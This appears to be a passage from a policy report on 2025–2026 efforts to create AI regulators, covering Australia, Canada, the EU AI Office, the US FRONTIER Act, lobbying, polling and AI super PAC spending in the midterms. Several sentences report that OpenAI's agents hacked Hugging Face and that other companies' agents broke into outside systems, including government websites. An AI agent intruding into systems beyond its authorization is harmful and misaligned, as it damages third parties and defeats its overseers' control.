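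The government did not create the office. Australians for AI Safety, a network of researchers and campaigners, later pressed for a body concerned with catastrophic risk. In its first open letter, in 2023, the network urged the industry minister, Ed Husic, to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. In a second letter, before the 2025 election, it asked for an AI safety institute and for an Australian AI Act with mandatory safeguards.

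Husic had moved toward the second request. In September 2024 his department proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. It offered three ways to impose them: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law for existing regulators to apply, or passing a new economy-wide AI Act, which could have had its own regulator.

Husic lost his post after the election. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, advised pausing the guardrails until reviews had found gaps that existing law could not fill. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. That figure is the possible gain from AI, not the share of it that the guardrails would have cost.

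The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The following week, in its National AI Plan, it gave the institute A$29.9 million, set its start for early 2026, and chose to rely on existing laws instead of the guardrails. Australians for AI Safety had got the less demanding half of what it asked for. The institute's job is to test models and advise regulators, which overlaps with what the Human Rights Commission wanted a commissioner to do. But the institute is part of the industry department, whereas the commissioner would have been independent of ministers.

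### Canada

Canada came closest to creating a regulator with strong powers. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The act would have imposed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, a term the government would define later by regulation. The minister of innovation could have demanded records, ordered an audit, required a company to fix problems the audit found and stopped the use of a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for the worst offenses could have reached C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

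An AI and Data Commissioner would have helped to enforce the law, but the minister would have chosen the commissioner from officials in the minister's own department, which also promotes Canada's AI industry. Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) argued in *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* that the law needed an independent commissioner. Canada already had a model in its Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament.

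Civil liberties groups made the same objection and complained that the government had not consulted the public before writing the bill. In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, offered amendments that would have listed the high-impact uses and given the commissioner more powers, but would have kept the commissioner inside the department. In 2024 a coalition of groups asked the government to separate the AI provisions from C-27 and rewrite them.

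The bill was still in a House of Commons committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended every unfinished government bill. The groups were right about the conflict of interest, but Canada got no commissioner of any kind. American groups run the same risk when they reject the FRONTIER Act over state laws.

Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the government would not reintroduce the old bill in full and would put more weight on economic benefits. That autumn his department gave the public 30 days to comment on a new AI strategy. Civil society groups called this far too short and organized their own "People's Consultation."

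Campaigners on catastrophic risk have also been active in Canada. ControlAI (2026) says its own work prompted a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, whose witnesses included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Canada has had a testing institute since November 2024, two months before the bill died.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union gave both jobs to one body, the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024. The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the office, authority over general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk," which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test models and require changes. The Commission can also restrict a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company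 up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater.

The office does not license models, since they do not need its approval in advance. It is also not independent, because it belongs to the Commission department that promotes Europe's digital industries, the same arrangement that Canadian groups opposed. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether the conflict between promoting and regulating the industry matters in practice.

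| | Proposed body | Powers | Outcome | Testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Authority | Coordinate regulators, accredit auditors | Bill lapsed in 2024 and 2026 | Since November 2023 |
| Australia | AI Safety Commissioner | Investigate, advise, publish guidance | Government did not create it | Announced November 2025 |
| Canada | AI and Data Commissioner | Help the minister order audits, repairs and shutdowns | Bill died in January 2025 | Since November 2024 |
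| European Union | AI Office | Demand documents, test models, order changes, support fines | Enforcement since August 2026 | Part of the AI Office |

### Why governments chose testing institutes

Cost explains little of the difference. Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its testing institute, or C$10 million a year on average, and C$5.1 million for the AI and Data Commissioner's office in its first year of enforcement. The European Commission planned about 140 staff for its AI Office, not many more than the British institute's technical team. Doing both regulation and testing would cost more than doing either alone, but the sums are small for a national government.

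Fear of losing investment or access to new models clearly influences ministers. Smith warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no law specifically for frontier models, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain most of its 7%. If Europe's stricter AI rules caused the whole gap between Britain and the EU, they would have affected about four releases in every hundred. That is a real but modest drawback, and the research does not measure investment.

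American pressure is harder to judge because much of it happens in private. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* summarizes a Guardian investigation in which campaigners worried that industry lobbying and the United States were making British ministers too cautious. The United States can change another country's technology policy. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

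But American pressure cannot have been the main cause in every country. Canada's bill died two weeks before Trump returned to office, after two and a half years in Parliament. Australia had left the Human Rights Commission's proposal unused since 2021. American pressure may better explain why governments have been slow to revive their plans than why the plans first failed.

A simpler explanation is that a testing institute needs no new law. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced one in October 2023 and launched it a week later at an international summit. Creating a regulator requires legislation, which companies that fear the regulator's powers and critics who think those powers are too weak can oppose together, as happened in Canada. Developers also have much less reason to oppose a testing institute, because they can refuse its requests.

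Governments had also promised one another to build AI safety institutes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the European Union and ten countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, agreed to work together through a network of them. Australians for AI Safety could therefore cite an existing promise when it asked its government for an institute, but not when it asked for an AI Act.

Europe had advantages that Britain, Australia and Canada lack. Its legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act instead of starting a new bill. The European Union also has about 450 million people, more than three times as many as the other three together, so a developer would lose far more by staying out of its market. A smaller country that acts alone has less bargaining power, which is one reason to copy rules that companies already follow elsewhere.

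Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in the United States, so they could not avoid a regulator there as easily as one in Britain, Australia or Canada. But a US regulator would also need a new law.

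## Has campaigning changed what legislators propose?

Campaigners have influenced the text of at least one major federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but Congress has not passed any of the frontier-model bills they support. Their influence is hard to measure. A legislator who strengthens a bill after receiving a group's letter may instead be responding to an accident, a company dropping its opposition, or an election that changed which party runs Congress, all of which happened in the second half of 2026.

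### How to tell the causes apart

Timing can rule out some explanations, since a request cannot have caused a change that the sponsors had already written. Specific wording can support others, since coincidence is unlikely when a bill uses one group's own name for an unusual idea the group has promoted. Sponsors also say whom they listened to, but this is weaker evidence because they have reason to flatter groups whose endorsements they want. Emails and early drafts would be better evidence, but congressional offices rarely publish them.

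Even a campaign that helped may deserve only part of the credit. Suppose legislators would add an emergency power to a bill 60% of the time after a serious incident, and 80% of the time if groups also campaigned for it. The campaign would then account for a quarter of the cases in which the power appeared:

$(0.80 - 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25$

### From the June draft to the November revisions

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, to get comments before introducing a bill. WEDI, a health care data group, sent its letter, *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), to an email address the sponsors had set up for comments. Most such letters never become public, so published statements show only part of the pressure on the sponsors.

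Much of the draft came from government itself. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says it incorporated several existing bipartisan bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it followed a new frontier-model bill in Illinois and the White House order on testing. The two sponsors praised the "serious work" of several states in their Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but argued that AI's risks cross state lines.

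The June draft's use of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is the best evidence that an outside group influenced the draft. Fathom, a nonprofit, had spent two years developing a plan for government-licensed verifiers under that name, according to its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Virginia ordered a study of the plan in April 2026, and Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot in May. The idea of licensed private regulators is older than Fathom, but the shared name and structure make it very likely that the group's work reached the sponsors.

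The table shows the main changes after June, and who had asked for them:

| Change | Earlier public request | Whom the sponsors credited |
|---|---|---|
| July: the bill displaces fewer state laws | Two union leaders and the Alliance for Secure AI by June 14; more than 130 organizations on June 18 | Stakeholders, for this change specifically |
| July: companies report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days | No prominent request, but New York and Illinois already had this deadline | Stakeholders, for reporting rules in general |
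| July: the Commerce Secretary can stop a model in an emergency | Anthropic, in the week after the draft | Nobody specifically |
| July: whistleblower protections and CAISI's budget disappear | Campaigners wanted the opposite | Nobody |
| November: evaluators have embedded access to the largest companies | Brad Carson, after the July incident; Zoë Baird on October 23 | Stakeholders, for the revisions in general |
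| November: officials can order corrections, or a pause if safeguards are inadequate | Americans for Responsible Innovation in July; 20 organizations on September 16 (both in broader terms) | Stakeholders, for the revisions in general |
| November: companies report near misses | No prominent request | Stakeholders, for the revisions in general |

#### The state-law clause

The evidence of influence is strongest for the narrower state-law clause. Trahan had faced significant pushback over displacing state laws before the draft came out, Roll Call reported, but she and Obernolte still included a three-year ban on state regulation of AI development. Opposition then grew on both left and right. By June 14, the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union had given the draft a "hard no," and Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, had called federal preemption a "non-starter,"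 according to the Washington Examiner. The 130 organizations sent their letter on June 18.

The sponsors limited the clause to three subjects in July. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, attributed this to seven weeks of feedback from stakeholders. Scott Peters, another sponsor, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in the same office's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. The groups had already asked for this change, and the sponsors credited them for it. But Roy's remark suggests that the sponsors also needed votes, and the groups' letters may have mattered mostly as a sign of which members would vote no.

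The groups had asked Congress to leave states free to go further, but they got only part of what they wanted, as the new clause was narrower but permanent. Some pressure also came from supporters of a single federal standard. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) praised the draft for including one, writing on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a research group within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation.

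#### What the groups said about both versions

Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had publicly raised concerns about the June draft. In July, Purser wrote that after "substantial engagement and feedback," the sponsors had produced the strongest AI safety proposal so far. AVERI separately said the new bill included much of what stakeholders had asked for, but the institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the July bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift."

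Trahan's office selected these statements for a press release, so they are not a fair sample. Campaign groups also have a reason to exaggerate their influence, since donors like to see results. The response from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is more useful evidence because it was largely critical. Carson, the group's president, still said the sponsors had addressed "some of the critical concerns raised by public interest groups."

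#### Changes with other explanations

The new emergency power is harder to credit to the campaigners. In their June letter, the organizations complained that the draft would not require any company to "keep a dangerous product off the market," according to Check My Ads. But they were arguing that the draft offered too little in exchange for state laws, and they did not propose a power to stop models. Anthropic proposed one in the week after the draft came out, in a policy framework that would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, Fathom reports.

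The export controls that the administration imposed on Anthropic that month may also have influenced the sponsors. Their July bill would have barred even the president from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to explain otherwise.

Other changes went against the campaigners. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen had warned in June that without federal workers to enforce the draft, "it's just words on paper," but the July bill dropped the draft's funding for CAISI. NetChoice, an industry group, had complained about an "aggressive auditing regime." According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July bill required an IVO only for the very largest developers, while the draft had set the threshold at $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers would still need ordinary audits, but NetChoice's members had more reason to welcome this change than Public Citizen did.

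#### The November revisions

Trahan published a summary of further changes on November 19 and defended them on December 1 in an essay, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). She says the revisions respond to "months of feedback" from a broad coalition and to new risks such as recursive self-improvement. She does not say which group suggested which change.

Embedded access for evaluators matches what Carson and Baird had asked for. The power to order a pause partly addresses ARI's complaint in July that the bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Near-miss reports are harder to trace, since no group or expert requested them in the ten statements Trahan's office had collected on the July bill.

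Companies and their employees had also raised some of these subjects early. OpenAI's June blueprint asked for policymakers to get regular updates on progress toward recursive self-improvement, according to Fathom. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees warned about automated AI research. By November, so many people had discussed the danger that no single person or group could reasonably claim credit for its inclusion in the bill.

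### Incidents, insiders and the election

The dates mostly rule out the most obvious rival explanation for the July bill, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and the U.S. House of Representatives' copy of the bill is time-stamped 10:56 the next morning. The sponsors could not have written its licensing system, audit rules and emergency procedures in a day. Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI's disclosure, which left time for small additions but probably not for new regulatory mechanisms.

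The OpenAI hack had more effect than campaigning on what legislators did next. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited it when the bill came out. On the same day, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented their shutdown bill as a response to the hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the hack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

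The September warnings from inside the companies added to the pressure. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month dominated by the debate over whether to slow frontier development. Besides the resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slower pace, AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into more outside systems, including government websites.

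On September 16, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House wrote to their leaders asking them to act immediately. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, linked the letter to the Hugging Face attack and to warnings from company leaders and researchers. The campaign groups sent their letter to the Senate the same day, so it cannot have prompted the House letter. The House members called the recent incidents "warning shots," a phrase ARI had used in July, but people worried about AI had been using it for years.

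Insiders' warnings are hard to separate from campaigning. The employees' July statement was itself a campaign, and although a resignation is one person's decision, campaign groups can help it reach legislators. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident strengthened the groups' case for urgent action, and their earlier work on audits and incident reports gave legislators more ready-made responses.

Companies' concessions made support for the FRONTIER Act less risky. OpenAI's June blueprint would only have let the government advise companies about dangerous models. The bill would let an official stop a release, but OpenAI had endorsed it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's own incident is a likely reason for the change, since the company could no longer argue convincingly that its internal controls were enough.

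The change of control in Congress probably explains much of the November timing. Within three days of their victory, Democrats were planning many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan writes that strong safety and transparency rules like those in her July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress." In July, Carson had objected to how the bill treated release decisions, and Trahan published her stronger version 16 days after the election. She may have accepted Carson's argument earlier and waited until she had the votes. The September warnings came between Carson's objection and the stronger version, so the timing cannot show how much of the change was due to the election.

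### The objection of September 29

A campaign can influence a bill's text without getting the bill passed. Senator Mark Warner's September bill included much of what the 20 organizations wanted, including enforceable standards and government access to models before release. Warner tried to pass it by unanimous consent on September 29, 13 days after their letter, and Senator Ted Cruz objected. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked fast-track attempts on two AI safety bills that month.

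One senator's objection does not show that most senators opposed the bill. Cruz was negotiating his own safety bill with Senators Thune and Klobuchar, so he may have objected to Warner's version, or to passing it without debate, more than to all binding rules. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed their voluntary accord the same day, which gave Republicans another reason to wait.

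Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Subramanyam had hoped a committee would take up the FRONTIER Act in September. Campaigners can help a sponsor improve a bill, but the Speaker and the majority leader decide whether their chambers spend time on it.

### How California's SB 1047 lost its regulator

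California's SB 1047 shows outside influence much more clearly, though that influence came from a company. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, and its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. It would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to review developers' safety certifications and issue guidance.

In July 2024 Anthropic sent Wiener, the bill's sponsor, a list of changes it wanted, including the removal of the division. An Assembly committee removed the division in mid-August and limited the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm occurred, which Anthropic had also wanted. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted a number of the company's reasonable amendments. The bill kept a nine-member board with narrower duties, such as updating the definition of the models it covered.

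After the concession, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. The 2025 law that followed created no regulator.

Eight California Democrats in Congress had told Newsom they would support a veto. They included Ro Khanna, who now wants a federal agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Peters, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act. The eight had also argued that Congress should handle such risks, so Khanna and Peters may have changed their minds less than their records suggest, and their proposals may be less of a victory for campaigners than they appear.

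### Two campaigns for a consumer agency

Two older campaigns for a new federal agency show that a campaign's own effort may have little effect on the outcome. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent most of the 1970s campaigning for a consumer protection agency. Its lawyers would have argued for consumers before other agencies and in court, but it would not have made rules. The House approved a version in 1971 by 344 votes to 44, but opponents in the Senate blocked it by refusing to end debate. Both chambers passed versions in 1975, but President Ford threatened a veto.

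The House rejected the proposed agency in February 1978 by 227 votes to 189, even though Jimmy Carter, who supported it, had won the presidency in 1976 and Democrats had kept both chambers. Its sponsors had renamed it and reduced its role to win votes. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives formed in 1972, had organized a large campaign against it. Voters' growing suspicion of government also contributed to the defeat.

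The campaign for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau succeeded in about three years. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor at Harvard, proposed a similar agency in a 2007 article, *Unsafe at Any Rate*. The financial crisis the next year showed millions of people the harm bad mortgages could do. More than 200 organizations formed Americans for Financial Reform in 2009 to campaign for new rules, and President Obama adopted Warren's idea that June. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, after its sponsors agreed to place it inside the Federal Reserve and exempt most car dealers.

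Warren and her allies had a detailed plan ready when the crisis came, but they also had an unusually favorable Senate. It passed the 2010 law 60 to 39, with 57 votes from Democrats and allied independents and three from Republicans. Supporters of an AI regulator will start 2027 in a similar position, with 56 votes. However, Obama wanted to sign the 2010 law, while Trump has generally opposed binding AI rules. OpenAI's July incident also did far less damage than the financial crisis, so it puts less pressure on reluctant senators.

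Americans for Financial Reform signed the June letter against the Great American AI Act. Its history helps explain why a group might reject a weak federal bill and wait for a better one. Nader's campaign shows the risk of waiting, since his supporters had a large majority in the House in 1971 and never got as many votes there again.

### What research on lobbying has found

Political scientists have tried to avoid relying on single cases by studying many issues at once. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and chose the issues at random, so famous disputes did not dominate the sample.

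On about six in ten issues, policy did not change over four years. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. Money predicted the winner poorly, partly because both sides of an issue often had well-funded groups. Defending existing policy was a much larger advantage than money, because opponents needed to stop a bill at only one stage while its supporters had to win at every stage.

Money may still have influence. The study covered issues on which somebody was already lobbying, so it could not measure how money affects which problems reach Washington. Existing policy may also reflect wealthy groups' past success. An industry that has never had a regulator starts with the advantage of the status quo, however much its opponents spend.

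Experiments can better isolate the effect of campaigning, but they usually measure votes, not the content of bills. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it. But in *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no clear effect from professional lobbying in four experiments in two state legislatures. Frontier AI attracts more attention and spending than the issues in these experiments, so a few calls or meetings would probably matter less.

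The finding about the status quo fits the record on AI well. Campaign groups won twice in 2025 when they defended existing state laws, but Congress did not act when they asked for a new federal regulator in 2026. The finding may also explain why the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act conceded the most on state laws in July. The groups only had to threaten to stop the bill to win on that issue, but they needed the sponsors to add whistleblower protections or an enforcement budget and find the votes for them.

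## Public opinion and election spending

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want safety rules for AI, but it is less clear that they want a new agency or that the issue changes how they vote. Rival groups spent $79 million on congressional races in 2026, partly to influence whether AI affects people's votes, but neither side had much success.

### Support for safety rules

The highest recently cited figure for public support of AI guardrails comes from a national poll that Quinnipiac University published on September 30, 2026. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), published in December, reported the poll's finding that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) notes that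 this share combines people who called guardrails "very" important with those who called them "somewhat" important. The question is easy to agree with because "guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary code to a licensing agency.

A more specific question in the same poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), got almost as much support, with 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that people favored this even when the question mentioned a drawback.

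In a Verasight poll of 1,690 adults, published in July 2026 as *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system. The second result is the closest these polls come to measuring support for the power that divides Congress. But describing the system as "risky" leaves out the hardest part of the question, because companies and officials usually disagree about whether a system is risky.

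Polls in which people must choose between safety and speed are more informative. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters that mentioned competition with China. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers a survey from August 2026, and Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) gives an earlier result from a question that stated the case for each side.

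| Poll | Safety or caution | Speed or innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47%: slow AI development | 24%: speed it up |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 80%: keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 9%: develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | About 80%: develop AI carefully | About 20%: advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
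| Rutgers, August 2026 | 59%: regulate AI strictly because of its risks | 25%: regulate it minimally to promote innovation |

Support for caution in these polls is lower than the 91% support for guardrails, but in every poll, people who favor caution outnumber those who favor speed by about two to one or more. The Rutgers figure is probably lower than Gallup's because strict regulation goes further than keeping some rules. Gallup also found majorities for government regulation and for independent experts testing AI systems, although its partner's main concern is American competitiveness.

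Most people think AI is developing too fast but don't want development to stop. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, about a September poll, says the public wants to slow development but not stop it. The Sanders–Casar bill, which would halt advanced work, may therefore have less public support than the general figures suggest.

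The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, tried to answer the complaint that such polls leave out the opposing case. On June 10 and 11, 2026, it asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies after giving them the main objection to each. The institute reports in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that mandatory standards beat every alternative, including a ban and no regulation, and that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal. The institute chose the wording of the objections, so an opponent might have produced smaller margins, but the results agree with those of pollsters who have no stake in the matter.

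### Support for a new agency

The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly favored a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, along with a government-designed safety test for models. The survey asked about an agency directly, which matters because a person can want rules but prefer that an existing department enforce them.

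*Great (public) expectations*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in December 2025, reports that 89% of the British public supports an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The institute has long argued for stronger AI laws, though its polling is more careful than most campaign polling. British ministers would rather rely on existing regulators, and people who want an independent one might or might not accept that approach after hearing the case for it.

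Americans are less sure who should be in charge of regulating AI, and Fox News found little agreement on this in December 2025. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in Fox News's May 2026 poll said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But only 51% gave the federal government responsibility for it, and more than half also gave the tech industry responsibility.

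Distrust probably explains some of this uncertainty. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Some voters who like the idea of a regulator may dislike the one they would get, because a president can now fire the heads of almost any agency.

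A better poll for Congress would ask people to choose among a new agency, an office in the Commerce Department and enforcement by existing agencies, after describing each option, its cost and its main weakness.

### How much the issue matters to voters

Political scientists distinguish support for a policy from its salience, meaning how much the issue affects a person's vote. In 2013, for example, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate bill to extend the checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Many of the bill's opponents were ready to vote against a senator over guns, while most supporters had other priorities.

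Asking people whether an issue is important is a poor way to measure salience, because nearly everything sounds important when a pollster mentions it. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters in a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy group, said it was essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combined two subjects, so someone worried only about jobs would have said yes. It also did not ask voters to weigh AI against prices or health care.

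In July, Axios concluded in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone. By November, however, data centers were influencing election results. Voters decided against AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats win. Bernie Sanders told CNN after the election that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country."

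Sanders is right if data centers count. But people oppose data centers mainly because of electricity bills, water and noise, and a national regulator for frontier models would do little about these. The votes show that AI companies have become unpopular enough to be a useful political target. They are much weaker evidence that a senator who blocks a safety bill will lose votes for doing so.

### Extinction or nearer harms

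Campaigners disagree about how to turn broad support into pressure on legislators. Some lead with the risk of human extinction because they think it is the most serious danger. Others want to start with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, and raise the risk of extinction later.

The best evidence for the second group is a British experiment reported in March 2026 by the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. The experiment randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores compare the messages and are not percentages of readers willing to act. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation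 included in the study.

Some campaigners think the same difference appears outside experiments. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI because signing a petition takes far less effort than going to a march.

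Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) tested news headlines on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read about catastrophic risks, others about present harms or benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other problems, at least after a single reading.

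The two experiments measured different things, so their results can both be right. A headline can make people more worried about extinction without giving them anything to do about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were already concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

A message's effect also depends on its audience. ControlAI's extinction message has persuaded many British parliamentarians, but mostly in private briefings, where its staff could answer objections. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy in a field experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did.

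A message can also win support for a different law from the one the campaign wants. A campaign about water and electricity might get more people to sign, but the legislators it persuades will probably restrict data centers rather than create a body to test frontier models. Messages about children's chatbots have a similar problem. The most useful experiment for a campaign that wants a frontier regulator would measure support for that regulator after each message, as well as willingness to act.

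### The two political networks

The industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It works through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to a candidate's campaign. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. With its affiliates, it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

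Two former members of Congress, Utah Republican Chris Stewart and Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, but Anthropic announced its own $20 million gift. A spokesman said the network could use that gift only to educate the public about AI policy.

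Both networks have separate funds for Democrats and Republicans, and their advertisements often avoid the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an ad from Leading the Future's Republican fund that called Chris Gober, a House candidate in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China." Gober won the primary, but the ad gave voters no reason to think their vote would affect AI policy.

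#### The New York primary

The networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Spending for Bores by Public First and other AI-focused funds totaled nearly $19 million (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). He finished a close second.

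Leading the Future beat its main target, Bores, while spending less than half as much as the other side. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. Bores argued that the race had moved AI from a minor issue to the forefront of politics. The spending made him better known, but no one can know whether he would have done better or worse if both networks had stayed out.

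#### The November results

In the general election Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, Stan reports. Its largest bet on a close race was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline." The table shows seven races that Sataua or White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted as competitive:

| Race | AI money | Result in November |
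|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican fund and a pro-data-center fund: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
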